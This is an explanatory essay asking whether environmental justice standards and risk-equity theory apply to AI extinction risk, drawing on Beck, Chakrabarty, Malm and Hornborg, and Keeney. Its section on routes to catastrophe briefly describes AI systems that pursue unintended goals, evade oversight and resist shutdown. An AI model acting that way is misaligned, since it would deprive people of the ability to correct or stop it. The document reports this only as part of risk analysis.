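# Environmental justice standards and catastrophic AI risk shared by all of humanity

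## What do environmental justice standards require, and what AI risk are they applied to?

Environmental justice is the demand that people share environmental burdens and benefits fairly, and that those affected take part in decisions about them. It grew into a social movement in the United States in the 1980s, when residents of poor and often Black communities fought landfills, incinerators and hazardous waste sites near their homes. It has since spread to disputes over mining, exports of toxic waste and climate change in many countries. The hazards that shaped it are in particular places, and only some people live near them.

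A number of researchers, and several heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, take seriously the possibility that AI could kill every human being, including the people who build it. People developed environmental justice standards in response to local hazards such as landfills. Whether those standards also apply to a danger that would threaten everyone, wherever they live, depends on exactly what the standards require.

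### Four demands

Much of the movement's language comes from a dispute in Warren County, North Carolina. In 1978 illegal dumpers sprayed fluid containing polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of toxic industrial chemicals, along about 270 miles of roadside in fourteen counties. The state decided to dig up the soil and bury it in the mostly Black community of Afton. More than 63% of Warren County's people belonged to minorities, and incomes were low, according to *The Environmental Justice Movement*, a paper from the law firm Kean Miller. In December 1978, two weeks before a public hearing, the state announced that public sentiment would not deter it from buying the land. It went ahead with the landfill in 1982 despite six weeks of protest and more than 500 arrests. Campaigners use the term "sacrifice zone" for a place like this, where residents lose their health or surroundings for benefits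 that go mostly to others.

The residents' complaint contains four separate demands:

- No group should bear a disproportionate burden, meaning a harm or risk markedly greater than that of a comparison group. One community took the waste of fourteen counties.
- Those who bear a burden should share in the benefit. The clean-up served everyone who lived or drove along 270 miles of road.
- Those affected should take part in the decision. A hearing that follows an announcement of this kind gives them little part in it.
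- Nobody should fall below a minimum of safety, whatever others suffer.

A policy can meet one of these demands and fail another. If North Carolina had dug fourteen leaking landfills, one in each county, no county could have complained of a disproportionate burden, but people in all of them would have had contaminated water. If the state had paid the people of Afton well without asking them, they would have shared in the benefit but had no say in the decision.

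Official texts in the United States support the four demands unevenly. The best known is Executive Order 12898, which President Bill Clinton signed in February 1994. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Actions To Address Environmental Justice in Minority Populations and Low-Income Populations* (1994), deals mainly with disproportionate burdens. It also required agencies to work to make documents and hearings understandable and accessible to the public. It required only that agencies not deny anyone the benefits of their programmes because of race, colour or national origin, which is much weaker than a claim that the neighbours of a hazard should profit from it. Support for the minimum of safety comes from an older statute, the National Environmental Policy Act, in which Congress recognised that "each person should enjoy a healthful environment". The Council on Environmental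 Quality, the White House body that oversaw compliance with both texts, quoted those words in its *Environmental Justice Guidance Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). The words are weak as law, but they set a standard for each person that does not depend on comparison with others.

### The American test, with numbers

The central duty in the 1994 order was to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse human health or environmental effects" of federal activities on minority and low-income populations. The order did not define this phrase, but an interagency group wrote an interpretation, which the Council on Environmental Quality attached to its guidance. For health effects, agencies were to consider whether the effects are significant or above generally accepted norms, whether the group's risk or rate of exposure "appreciably exceeds" that of the general population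 or another appropriate comparison group, and whether the group suffers cumulative or multiple exposures. Because the test covers risks as well as injuries, an agency can apply it before anyone has fallen ill.

Suppose an incinerator stands in a poor town of 5,000 people, in a county of 100,000. Its smoke gives each resident of the town a cancer risk of 4 in 10,000, and each of the other 95,000 people in the county a risk of 1 in 10,000. The town's risk is 4 times as high, a difference of 3 in 10,000. An analyst can also compare expected cases, which are 5,000 × 4/10,000 = 2 in the town and 95,000 × 1/10,000 = 9.5 in the rest of the county. The town therefore has 5% of the county's people and about 17% of its expected cases. The burden looks disproportionate on any of these measures, although the guidance sets no numerical threshold for "appreciably".

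The result depends heavily on which groups the analyst compares. If the analyst compares the town with another industrial town, where the risk is 3.5 in 10,000, the ratio drops to about 1.1. If the analyst treats the whole county as the affected area, the average risk is 1.15 in 10,000, only slightly above a neighbouring county's 1 in 10,000. The risk to people living next to the incinerator is the same in either case. The interagency group saw a related problem and advised agencies to choose a unit of analysis that does not artificially dilute or inflate the affected minority population.

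The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the danger. Risks of 4 in a billion and 1 in a billion have the same ratio of 4, and few people would worry about either. This is why the test covers both whether an effect is high and whether it is disproportionate. The opposite case, a high risk that everyone shares equally, is a bigger problem for the test. If the smoke spread evenly and everyone in the county faced a risk of 40 in 10,000, the town's risk would be ten times what it was before, but its ratio to the rest of the county would fall from 4 to 1.

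Even a clear finding of disproportion did not stop a project. Under the guidance, such a finding was supposed to make an agency pay closer attention to alternative sites, mitigation, monitoring and the community's preferences. The order itself created no right that anyone could enforce in court, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025 through Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025).

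The order would have been a poor legal instrument against AI risk in any case. It bound federal agencies, but private companies build the most capable AI. It also covered only populations in the United States and its territories, although the risk is worldwide. The moral idea can still apply to AI risk, as can the practice of asking whose burden is the basis for comparison whenever someone alleges a disproportionate one.

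### Exposure, vulnerability and two sizes of catastrophe

Exposure means being where a hazard can reach you. Vulnerability means how badly a given exposure hurts you and how well you can recover. If smoke covers a street, a family with an asthmatic child and no savings has the same exposure as the family next door but is more vulnerable. The Council on Environmental Quality accounted for vulnerability when it asked agencies to consider a population's physical sensitivity and the social and economic conditions that may amplify a hazard.

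Writers on AI do not always distinguish exposure to a hazard from susceptibility to harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI experts, uses "vulnerability" to mean both who is exposed and how badly. Readers therefore cannot tell from its results which people a hazard is most likely to reach and which people it would hurt most.

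Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human. A survivable catastrophe kills or ruins very many people worldwide but leaves survivors. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, gives some idea of the scale. Catastrophic risk is the chance of either.

Other papers draw these lines elsewhere, which makes their figures hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, and from which humanity can eventually recover. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a scale on which a catastrophe begins at one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. "Existential" risk, a common term in the field, covers more than extinction. Grey and Segerie also include the permanent disempowerment of humanity and a permanent totalitarian regime.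 This difference matters greatly for questions of justice, because people are still alive under a permanent tyranny and some of them rule the others.

### How AI might cause either

AI already does some local harm, such as the pollution data centres can cause nearby. The literature on catastrophic AI risk is about other routes to harm, four of which come up repeatedly.

People may use AI to attack others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several AI developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Attackers would also need materials, and it remains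 hard to tell how much that still holds them back. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

A second route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. In the usual account, a system has goals that differ from those its makers intended. To cause a catastrophe, it would also need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut it down, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that humans might also cause a loss of control deliberately, by releasing highly agentic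 systems, which pursue goals with little supervision.

AI could cause wars to escalate. Autonomous weapons remove human oversight from decisions to kill. If two hostile states both rely on them, a malfunction on one side may trigger a response from the other before any officer has judged whether it was an attack. Between nuclear powers, the exchange could lead to nuclear war. Grey and Segerie add that competition pushes rivals to deploy systems before testing them properly.

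The last route is a gradual loss of human economic and political power, which requires neither an attacker nor an AI that resists human control. Companies and governments hand tasks over to AI one after another because it does them more cheaply or better. People then lose the bargaining power that came from being needed, and control passes to whoever owns the systems, or humans lose it entirely. Economists disagree about the early steps. According to Bengio and colleagues, some expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others argue that wages and employment would fall greatly if AI outperformed humans at nearly all tasks.

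Probably not all of these routes lead to extinction. An engineered pandemic, a collapse of power grids or a war would most likely leave some survivors, and gradual disempowerment might kill few people for a long time. Loss of control is the easiest to connect with extinction, because a system that had reasons to eliminate people would not die down on its own, as an epidemic or a war may.

### How serious, and how disputed

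Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Their evidence stops at December 2025, so the judgment is no longer current. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed agents with high levels of cyber autonomy among its new findings, but still described the evidence as showing component capabilities rather than full loss of control. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. The panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments continued existing practices. Among the five risks rated most severe, dangerous capabilities had the highest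 chance, at 21.5%. These figures are averages of the experts' beliefs, and the threshold for catastrophe was low enough to include a purely financial disaster.

Estimates of the chance of extinction vary more, and there are no past cases to check them against. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues, put it at roughly 3% this century. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects individual estimates that reach 50% and, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, 70% within three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature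 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race, reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%.

### A burden with no comparison group

An AI catastrophe short of extinction may repeat something like the pattern of Warren County. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable to AI risks and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing them to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Bystanders, the people exposed to AI risk who neither build AI nor decide how others build it, are in roughly the same position as the residents of Afton were.

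Extinction does not fit the pattern, because the demand against disproportionate burdens compares one group with another, and extinction would affect every group. The tournament's 3%, the lowest of the extinction estimates above, equals 300 in 10,000, or seventy-five times the risk beside the imaginary incinerator. But a farmer in Malawi and the head of an AI company face the same risk if they are the same age. The ratio between their risks is 1 and the difference is 0, and both numbers would stay the same if the risk rose to 30%.

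## Does a danger that spares no one put an end to questions of inequality?

If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, class, race and nationality may seem irrelevant to it. Sociologists and historians have argued over a similar idea since the 1980s, first about pollution and nuclear war and later about climate change. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made the best-known case for it in *Risk Society* (1986), which opens with the chapter *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*.

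### Smog and the boomerang effect

Beck believed that conflict in rich industrial countries had begun to shift from who gets the wealth that industry produces toward who has to live with its hazards, such as radioactivity, pesticides in food and acid in the air. He wrote that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", a phrase critics have quoted ever since. A rich family eats better than a poor one, but if both live in the same city, they breathe the same air and get their water from the same pipes.

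Hazards also come back to the people who profit from them, which Beck called the boomerang effect. Between 1951 and 1983, German farmers increased their use of artificial fertiliser about 2.6-fold, from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare. Grain yields only doubled and potato yields rose by a fifth, while intensive farming wore out the soil the farmers depended on. Wealthy countries that had moved dangerous chemical production abroad got the pesticides back in imported fruit, cacao beans and tea leaves. The effect can also be financial, since land near a new power plant loses value even if nobody there falls ill.

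Beck's extreme case was a nuclear world war, which would destroy the aggressor too. He compared the Earth in such a war to an ejector seat that works the same way regardless of wealth, race or region. He drew the political conclusion that people harmed by a hazard, unlike workers fighting owners over wages, face no opponent who gains what they lose. Their illness, he argued, takes nothing away from others, who are at most "not-yet-affected".

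Beck conceded that risks often follow class, with wealth collecting at the top and risks at the bottom. Cheap housing stands near factories, and people with savings can move away, buy a second house or choose cleaner food. He also mocked a German expert council for reporting that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average". By the same reasoning, two men have eaten one apple each on average even if one of them ate both. Internationally, he saw a systematic attraction between extreme poverty and extreme risk. Companies had moved their most hazardous plants to poor countries. A gas leak from one of these plants, in the Indian city of Bhopal, killed some 3,000 people within a week and injured as many as 200,000, according to the news report he quoted.

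He still thought these inequalities were not the main point, because people have fewer private ways to escape hazards as they grow. Bottled water and organic vegetables help for a while, but people cannot stop breathing when the air is polluted.

### Who can buy protection

Environmental justice scholars had evidence against the slogan almost as soon as it appeared. In 1987 the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination that had supported the Warren County protests, published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*. It found that race was more strongly associated with the location of commercial hazardous waste facilities than any other factor tested, including household income and home values. When Beck listed what makes the same pollutant mean different things to different people, he named age, gender, diet, work and education but not race. His concessions were mostly about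 class, so they do not cover race, the American movement's main concern.

The sociologist Dean Curran reached the opposite conclusion to Beck's in *Risk Society and the Distribution of Bads* (2013). If industry produces more hazards, the ability to avoid them becomes more valuable, and that ability depends heavily on money. Growing risk could therefore widen class differences even if nobody escapes it altogether.

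A hazard can reach everyone and still make inequality worse, so Beck and Curran can both be right about the same city. Suppose a home air filter removes three quarters of the smog, and only rich households can afford one. When the smog outside measures 20 units, the poor breathe 20 and the rich breathe 5. If it rises to 80 units, the poor breathe 80 and the rich 20. The rich then breathe air as bad as the poor did before, which fits the boomerang effect, but the gap has grown from 15 units to 60, as Curran would expect. Beck needed to show that protection stops working, and it works rather well against much ordinary pollution.

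### The argument about lifeboats

Climate change looked like a better case for Beck's idea, since no household can filter the climate. In *The Climate of History*, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty (2009) wrote that global warming differs from the crises of capitalism because "there are no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". He cited a drought in Australia and fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California. He expected warming to worsen inequality and to benefit some people for a time, but he thought a history of capitalism could not explain the whole crisis.

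Chakrabarty thinks of humanity as a species because of the conditions that human life needs. About ten thousand years ago, the planet's temperature settled within a range in which grasses such as barley and wheat could grow, and people began to farm. They had not caused the change and could not have prevented it. Capitalist and socialist societies have all depended on that range of temperatures, and both kinds burned fossil fuels in much the same way. He concluded that warming threatens conditions more basic than any economic system, and that people cannot understand the threat without seeing themselves as one form of life among others.

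Chakrabarty anticipated the objection from the left that words like "species" and "mankind" hide the guilt of rich countries and rich people. He answered that speaking of a species is compatible with "common but differentiated responsibility", the principle in climate diplomacy that all countries must act but some owe more than others.

Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg (2014) were not satisfied with this. In *The geology of mankind?*, they argued that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. Only the owners of capital could install steam engines in nineteenth-century Britain, and they were a tiny minority even there. By 2008 the advanced capitalist countries had 18.8% of the world's population but had emitted 72.7% of the carbon dioxide released since 1850. In the early 2000s the richest 7% of people produced half of all emissions and the poorest 45% produced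 7%, so the average person in the richest group emitted about 46 times as much as the average person in the poorest. Population growth cannot explain the rise in emissions. Between 1820 and 2010 the population grew by a factor of 6.6 and emissions by a factor of about 655, so emissions per person rose roughly a hundredfold.

Malm and Hornborg also rejected the claim about lifeboats. They compared the effects of Hurricane Katrina on Black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans, of Hurricane Sandy on Haiti and Manhattan, and of rising seas on Bangladesh and the Netherlands. In each pair, both places faced the same kind of hazard, but one was far better protected. They wrote that the rich will have lifeboats for as long as human societies exist. They also thought that attributing climate change to the human species as a whole was politically harmful as well as wrong, because it gives people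 no basis for challenging those who profit from fossil fuels.

Other critics made the same point. Jessica Barnes, whom Chakrabarty (2016) quoted and answered in *Whose Anthropocene?*, observed that a fire in a wealthy neighbourhood probably does less damage to households with insurance, fire-safety measures and cars in which to flee. This is a strong reply to his 2009 examples, which show that disasters reach the rich but not that the rich lack lifeboats. Insurance and cars are like lifeboats because they help people once disaster has struck.

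Chakrabarty replied in 2016 that rich and poor "are not affected in the same way, but they are all affected". He accepted that the harm falls more heavily on the poor "for now and in the immediate future", and shifted his claim to more extreme warming. A climate that passed a tipping point and caused a mass extinction of species, he argued, would not serve the rich well. A population collapse would hurt the poor much more, but it would also deprive capitalism of the cheap labour it has relied on. He found it ironic that scholars on the left agreed with some rich people that money would always buy a way out. If that were true, he asked, why would rich countries act on warming unless the poor could force them to?

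This was a considerable retreat from "no lifeboats", since a rich person may be worse off on a damaged planet, and even lose a fortune to climate change, but still survive. Chakrabarty (2021) nevertheless kept the original sentence in his book *The Climate of History in a Planetary Age*, and noted that fires had returned to Australia and California as he was writing. In a nearby sentence, he changed the 2009 essay's description of climate change from an unintended consequence of human actions to largely a mixture of intended and unintended consequences. In *Author's Response*, a later reply to reviewers, he called the history of capitalism, empire, slavery and racism a necessary but insufficient framework. By then he and his critics disagreed less about who had caused the damage than about whether money could protect anyone from the worst of it.

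### Whose world would end

Some Indigenous and postcolonial writers object that both sides of the lifeboat argument assume the catastrophe is still to come. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, argued in *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through much of what others now dread from climate change, including the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures, and that some of them now live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury made a similar complaint in *Worlding Beyond 'the' 'End' of 'the World'* (2020). They argued that much writing about the end of the world treats the fall of a white-dominated social order as the end of humanity, and overlooks both the peoples whose worlds that order destroyed and the futures those peoples imagine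 for themselves.

The objection has limited force against literal extinction. The descendants of people who survived colonisation would die with everyone else, and whatever they had rebuilt would be lost. Their past losses would not make the event any less total. But Whyte's argument does show that a people can lose nearly everything that made up its world while the human population keeps growing, and a measure of extinction risk would not include that loss.

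The objection is much stronger against wider definitions of existential risk, such as Grey and Segerie's, which includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Whole peoples have lost control over their land, laws and children to more powerful groups. When writers call that condition an unprecedented danger because AI might impose it on everybody, a reader from one of these peoples may fairly ask why it became a catastrophe for humanity only when it threatened the powerful.

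From the start, Chakrabarty also took seriously the question of who gets to speak for "us". People can infer that they belong to a species, he wrote, but "one never experiences being a concept". He called for a global approach to politics "without the myth of a global identity", in which a shared sense of catastrophe brings together people who have little else in common. The literary scholar Ursula Heise complained that this leaves the universal "we" without positive content, and Chakrabarty agreed that it does. His reason came from the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who feared that any positive account of what all humanity is or wants would let one part of humanity oppress another in the name of the whole.

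*Beyond the Intimations of Mortality*, an essay on his work, finds the 2009 argument apolitical. An empty "we" does give little guidance about what anyone should do, but it may be enough for a claim about extinction, which requires only that everyone would die. The problem arises when a government or company goes on to say which future humanity wants, or which losses humanity would accept to avoid extinction.

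### Why extinction is different from smog

Smog and warming affect people to different degrees, and people can protect themselves by moving, installing filters, building sea walls or insuring their homes. These measures cost money, so people who can afford them are better protected than people who can't. Beck's slogan is therefore wrong about a great deal of pollution, including smog, and Beck himself supplied some of the evidence.

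Death has no degrees of this kind, which changes what protection is worth. In the city with the air filters, suppose that breathing 20 units or more of smog is fatal. When the smog outside reaches 20, the poor die and the rich, who breathe 5, survive. The rich also survive at 40 and 60, but at 80 they breathe 20 units and die too. The filter still removes three quarters of the smog, but it no longer saves anyone. The inequality in survival ends abruptly at 80, and just below that level only people with filters live.

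A catastrophe that kills nearly everyone may be far more unequal than ordinary pollution, even though one that kills everyone would have a perfectly equal result. Inequality between rich and poor may therefore not shrink gradually as the death toll approaches extinction.

Malm and Hornborg say the rich will have lifeboats "as long as there are human societies on Earth". That condition excludes only extinction, so a reader can accept everything they say about New Orleans and Bangladesh and still hold that money would not save anyone from extinction. Beck's image of the ejector seat may fit nuclear war poorly, since many people far from the targets might survive, but it does fit an event that leaves no survivors.

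That fit is partly a matter of definition, however. If a billionaire's bunker kept its occupants alive and they had descendants, the event would count as a survivable catastrophe, no matter how many others had died. "Nobody escapes extinction" is true by definition, like "nobody survives a fatal accident", so we can't infer from it how likely any particular AI disaster is to kill everyone. How likely a refuge is to work depends on the kind of disaster, and the evidence on refuges concerns survivable catastrophes. AI poses some risk of both extinction and survivable catastrophe, so questions about lifeboats remain open as long as survival is possible.

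Extinction could also be gradual, and only a sudden one would affect everyone equally. If AI systems slowly took over the land and energy that people need for food, as in some accounts of the loss of human power, the poorest would probably go hungry first and the owners of stores and land last. Everyone would eventually die, but some would live years longer than others, and the rich might use those years to keep food from the poor.

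### Exposure, responsibility and interest

Writers in this debate often fail to distinguish three claims: that a danger reaches everyone equally, that everyone is equally responsible for it, and that everyone has an equal interest in preventing it. A person can accept any one and reject the other two.

Beck's slogan and Chakrabarty's "they are all affected" are mainly about exposure, while the critics' best evidence, such as insurance and sea walls, is about vulnerability, so the two sides often argue about different things. Warming makes neither exposure nor vulnerability equal. Bangladesh and the Netherlands both face rising seas but differ greatly in how well they can cope, and some countries have no coast. In a sudden extinction, everyone is exposed, and everyone is equally vulnerable because nobody recovers. Beck's thesis holds for extinction in this respect. Whether this also makes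 the risk fair depends on how one measures equality of risk.

Even if a catastrophe would kill everyone, it doesn't follow that everyone is equally responsible for it. If radiation from a nuclear world war reached a village in a country that never owned a bomb, the villagers would be no more to blame than if the war had spared them, and the generals who started it would be no less responsible if they died too. Malm and Hornborg's emission figures support the same conclusion about warming, which Chakrabarty never denied.

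Chakrabarty also wrote that a nuclear war would be a conscious decision by those in power, while warming is a by-product of what very many people do. An extinction through loss of control over AI would share something with both. The developers would not have intended it, just as nobody intended to warm the planet, but the leaders of the few companies that build the most capable systems decide knowingly whether to go on. Responsibility is therefore much more concentrated than for warming, where even the richest 7% of the world's people number hundreds of millions. This makes it even less accurate to say that humanity is endangering itself through AI development than through climate change.

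The claim that everyone has an equal interest in prevention matters most in politics, because it offers a reason to expect the powerful to act without being forced. Chakrabarty relied on it when he appealed to the "enlightened self-interest" of rich countries and mentioned the American climate scientist James Hansen, whose book on future storms was about his own grandchildren. Mike Davis, an American historian and activist, was less hopeful. In Verso's *Who Will Build the Ark?*, he predicted that in a warmer world inequality would have "a meteorological mandate" and that rich northern countries would have little incentive to help the rest. Both can be right, since a rich country may have good reason to avoid the worst warming but little reason to pay for sea walls in other countries.

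With extinction there is no such division between protecting oneself and protecting others, because any measure that prevents it saves everyone. A rich person therefore cannot buy private protection. In this respect Chakrabarty's argument from self-interest works better for extinction than for the climate crisis he had in mind. It also depends on the rich knowing that they have no way out. If they wrongly believe that a bunker would save them, they will act on that belief, and the mistake cannot be corrected after extinction.

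Beck also noticed that ecological damage hurts the powerful while they can still respond, by lowering their harvests and the value of their land, whereas a nuclear war causes no such losses beforehand. Once it has happened, Beck wrote, "nothing exists any more". The same would be true of a sudden extinction caused by AI. The harm would reach those who caused it only once, too late for them to learn from it. Lesser accidents might give some warning, but a company could be making record profits right up to the end. Beck also feared that people would stop thinking about a danger they could not escape, so a threat to everyone could lead to widespread indifference instead of action.

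Even people who fully understand the danger may want different amounts of prevention. An old person has fewer years to lose than a child. Someone with an incurable disease may accept a risk in exchange for faster medical research, and an investor may accept it for a fortune. All of them want to avoid extinction, but they disagree about how much else to give up to make it less likely. A bystander who expects nothing from AI has much less reason to accept the risk than a developer who faces the same risk.

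## Is a risk fair if everyone runs it equally?

A developer and a bystander of the same age face the same chance of dying in an extinction, but that does not necessarily make the risk fair between them. Decision theorists have studied the fairness of deadly risks since about 1980, mostly those from power plants, accidents and epidemics, and they started from a complaint much like the one in Warren County. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the American decision analyst Ralph Keeney observed that a small group often bears the risk of a large project while a different group gets the benefits. He looked for formulas that would let a planner weigh this unfairness along with the number of deaths.

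### Four policies with one expected death

Suppose a planner must choose one of four policies for a group of four people:

- Policy A: one named person, Anna, dies and the other three live.
- Policy B: a fair lottery picks one of the four, who dies.
- Policy C: each person has a 1/4 chance of death, independently of the others.
- Policy D: there is a 1/4 chance that all four die and a 3/4 chance that all four live.

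The expected number of deaths is one under every policy, so a planner who looked only at that number would have no reason to prefer one policy over another. But the policies differ in how equally they treat people. Ex ante equality is equality of people's chances of harm before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post equality is equality of what actually happens to them. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished the two and tied ex ante equality to the fairness of the process that leads to the deaths.

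One simple way to measure ex post inequality is to count the pairs of people in which one dies and the other lives. Four people form six pairs. If exactly one person dies, three of the pairs are divided this way. Under policy C, each pair has a 3/8 chance of being divided, so an average of 2.25 pairs are divided. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected toll of one death, measures how widely the death toll is spread.

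| Policy | Each person's chance of death | Ex ante | Divided pairs, on average | Variance of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for Anna, 0 for the rest | Unequal | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | Equal | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1/4 | Equal | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| D | 1/4 | Equal | 0 | 3 |

Policy D is perfectly equal on both counts and has the widest spread of deaths. The last two columns must add up to 3 in every row. If *d* people die, there are *d*(4 − *d*) divided pairs, and with expected deaths fixed at one, the average number of divided pairs is 3 minus the variance in deaths. So on this measure, the planner cannot make outcomes more equal without also making the death toll more spread out.

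Many people would nevertheless hesitate over D because it might kill everybody. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding many deaths at once. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of the field, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) explain that a catastrophe-averse person, given two risks with the same expected deaths, prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Such a person would rank A and B first, then C, then D. Their example is the American President and Vice President, who take separate planes so that one crash cannot kill both. They contrast this with the economist Thomas Schelling's advice to a family of four choosing among four planes, one of them defective. He thought the family should fly together because each member's chance of survival is the same either way and nobody would be left to grieve.

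### Keeney's conflict

Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for equal risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose one person has a 0.2 chance of death and another has none, and a planner can change this to independent risks of 0.1 each. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but the chance that both people die rises from zero to 0.01.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
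|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of 0.2 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Risks of 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Equalising the risks means that both people can now die, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It also raises the chance that nobody dies from 0.80 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and lowers the chance that exactly one person dies from 0.20 to 0.18.

Now suppose the planner uses a utility function, which gives each number of deaths a value, and chooses the option with the highest average value. Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(2) for the values of no deaths, one death and two deaths. The planner prefers the equal risks only if

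0.81*u*(0) + 0.18*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(2) > 0.80*u*(0) + 0.20*u*(1),

which simplifies to *u*(0) + *u*(2) > 2*u*(1). A planner with these values would rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one certain death. Economists call this risk-prone, and it is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

Making independent risks more equal without changing their sum widens the spread of total deaths, however many people are involved. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*. Take two people with risks *p* and *q*, where *q* is larger, and move an amount *δ* of risk from the second to the first without reversing their order. The chance that both die rises by the positive amount *δ*(*q* − *p* − *δ*), and the chance that both live rises by the same amount. Everyone else's risks are unchanged, so the spread of the total grows.

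The conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe is tiny for the hazards that environmental justice usually deals with. If a regulator replaces a risk of 2 in 10,000 for one person with a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of two people, the chance that both die rises from zero to 1 in 100 million. Few people would keep an unfair distribution of pollution to avoid that increase. Keeney's theorem matters more as a warning that fairness and avoiding catastrophe are separate aims.

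### Broome's objection

In *Equity in Risk Bearing* (1982), the philosopher John Broome rejected the conclusion that people who care about fairness must like to gamble with lives. He argued that the conclusion doesn't follow because utility functions of the kind Keeney used are incompatible with valuing fairness.

Exactly one person dies under either policy A or policy B, so a utility function over the number of deaths has to give them the same value. Yet B seems fairer, because Anna gets the same chance as everybody else. Including the victim's name in the description of each outcome does not help. If the planner thinks each person's death is equally bad, the value of B is the average of four equal values, so B cannot be better than any one of those outcomes. B's fairness lies in how the victim is chosen, which the value of the final outcome does not include.

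Someone can therefore prefer risks of 0.1 and 0.1 to risks of 0.2 and 0 because the division is fair, and still dislike the extra 0.01 chance of a double death. Keeney's inequality describes a planner who cares only about the death toll, and it would be odd for such a planner to want equal risks. But Keeney is still right that equalising independent risks widens the spread in the number of deaths, so a planner who wants both fairness and safety from catastrophe has to give up some of one for the other.

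### Dying alone and dying together

Keeney's result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, in which one event usually threatens many people together. They extend the analysis to linked risks and derive the conditions under which a stronger correlation makes a risk more catastrophic.

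If the two people each face a risk of 0.1 and a single explosion would kill both or neither, the chance of two deaths is 0.1, ten times what it was with independent risks. If a lottery can pick one of them but never both, the chance of two deaths is 0, and the death toll has exactly the same distribution as under the unequal risks of 0.2 and 0. In that case, equalizing the risks does not make a catastrophe more likely. The same is true of policy B, which is as fair ex ante as C or D and has no spread in its death toll. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Keeney's conflict remains as long as moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one does not weaken the correlation between their risks.

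A planner often doesn't know how people's risks are linked. Blanchet and colleagues show that equality then has a different drawback, because it makes the number of deaths more uncertain. If one person is certain to die and another is certain to live, there will be one death. If each has a 1/2 chance of dying, there may be exactly one death, an even chance of none or two, or any distribution between these. They prove that one division of risk is more equal than another exactly when it allows every death toll distribution that the other allows, and possibly more. In the example with four people, everyone has a 1/4 chance of death in B, C and D, so people who know only that a risk is equal don't know whether it threatens one of them or all of them.

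In *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008) argue that even knowing each person's risk and the death toll in full leaves something out. In one example, four passengers are on a sinking boat and the lifeboat holds two. The skipper can draw lots, so that two passengers certainly die, or put all four in the lifeboat, which then has a 1/2 chance of sinking with everyone aboard. Either way, each passenger has a 1/2 chance of dying. A skipper who wants to avoid a catastrophe draws lots, while one who thinks it fairer for people to share a common fate puts all four in the lifeboat.

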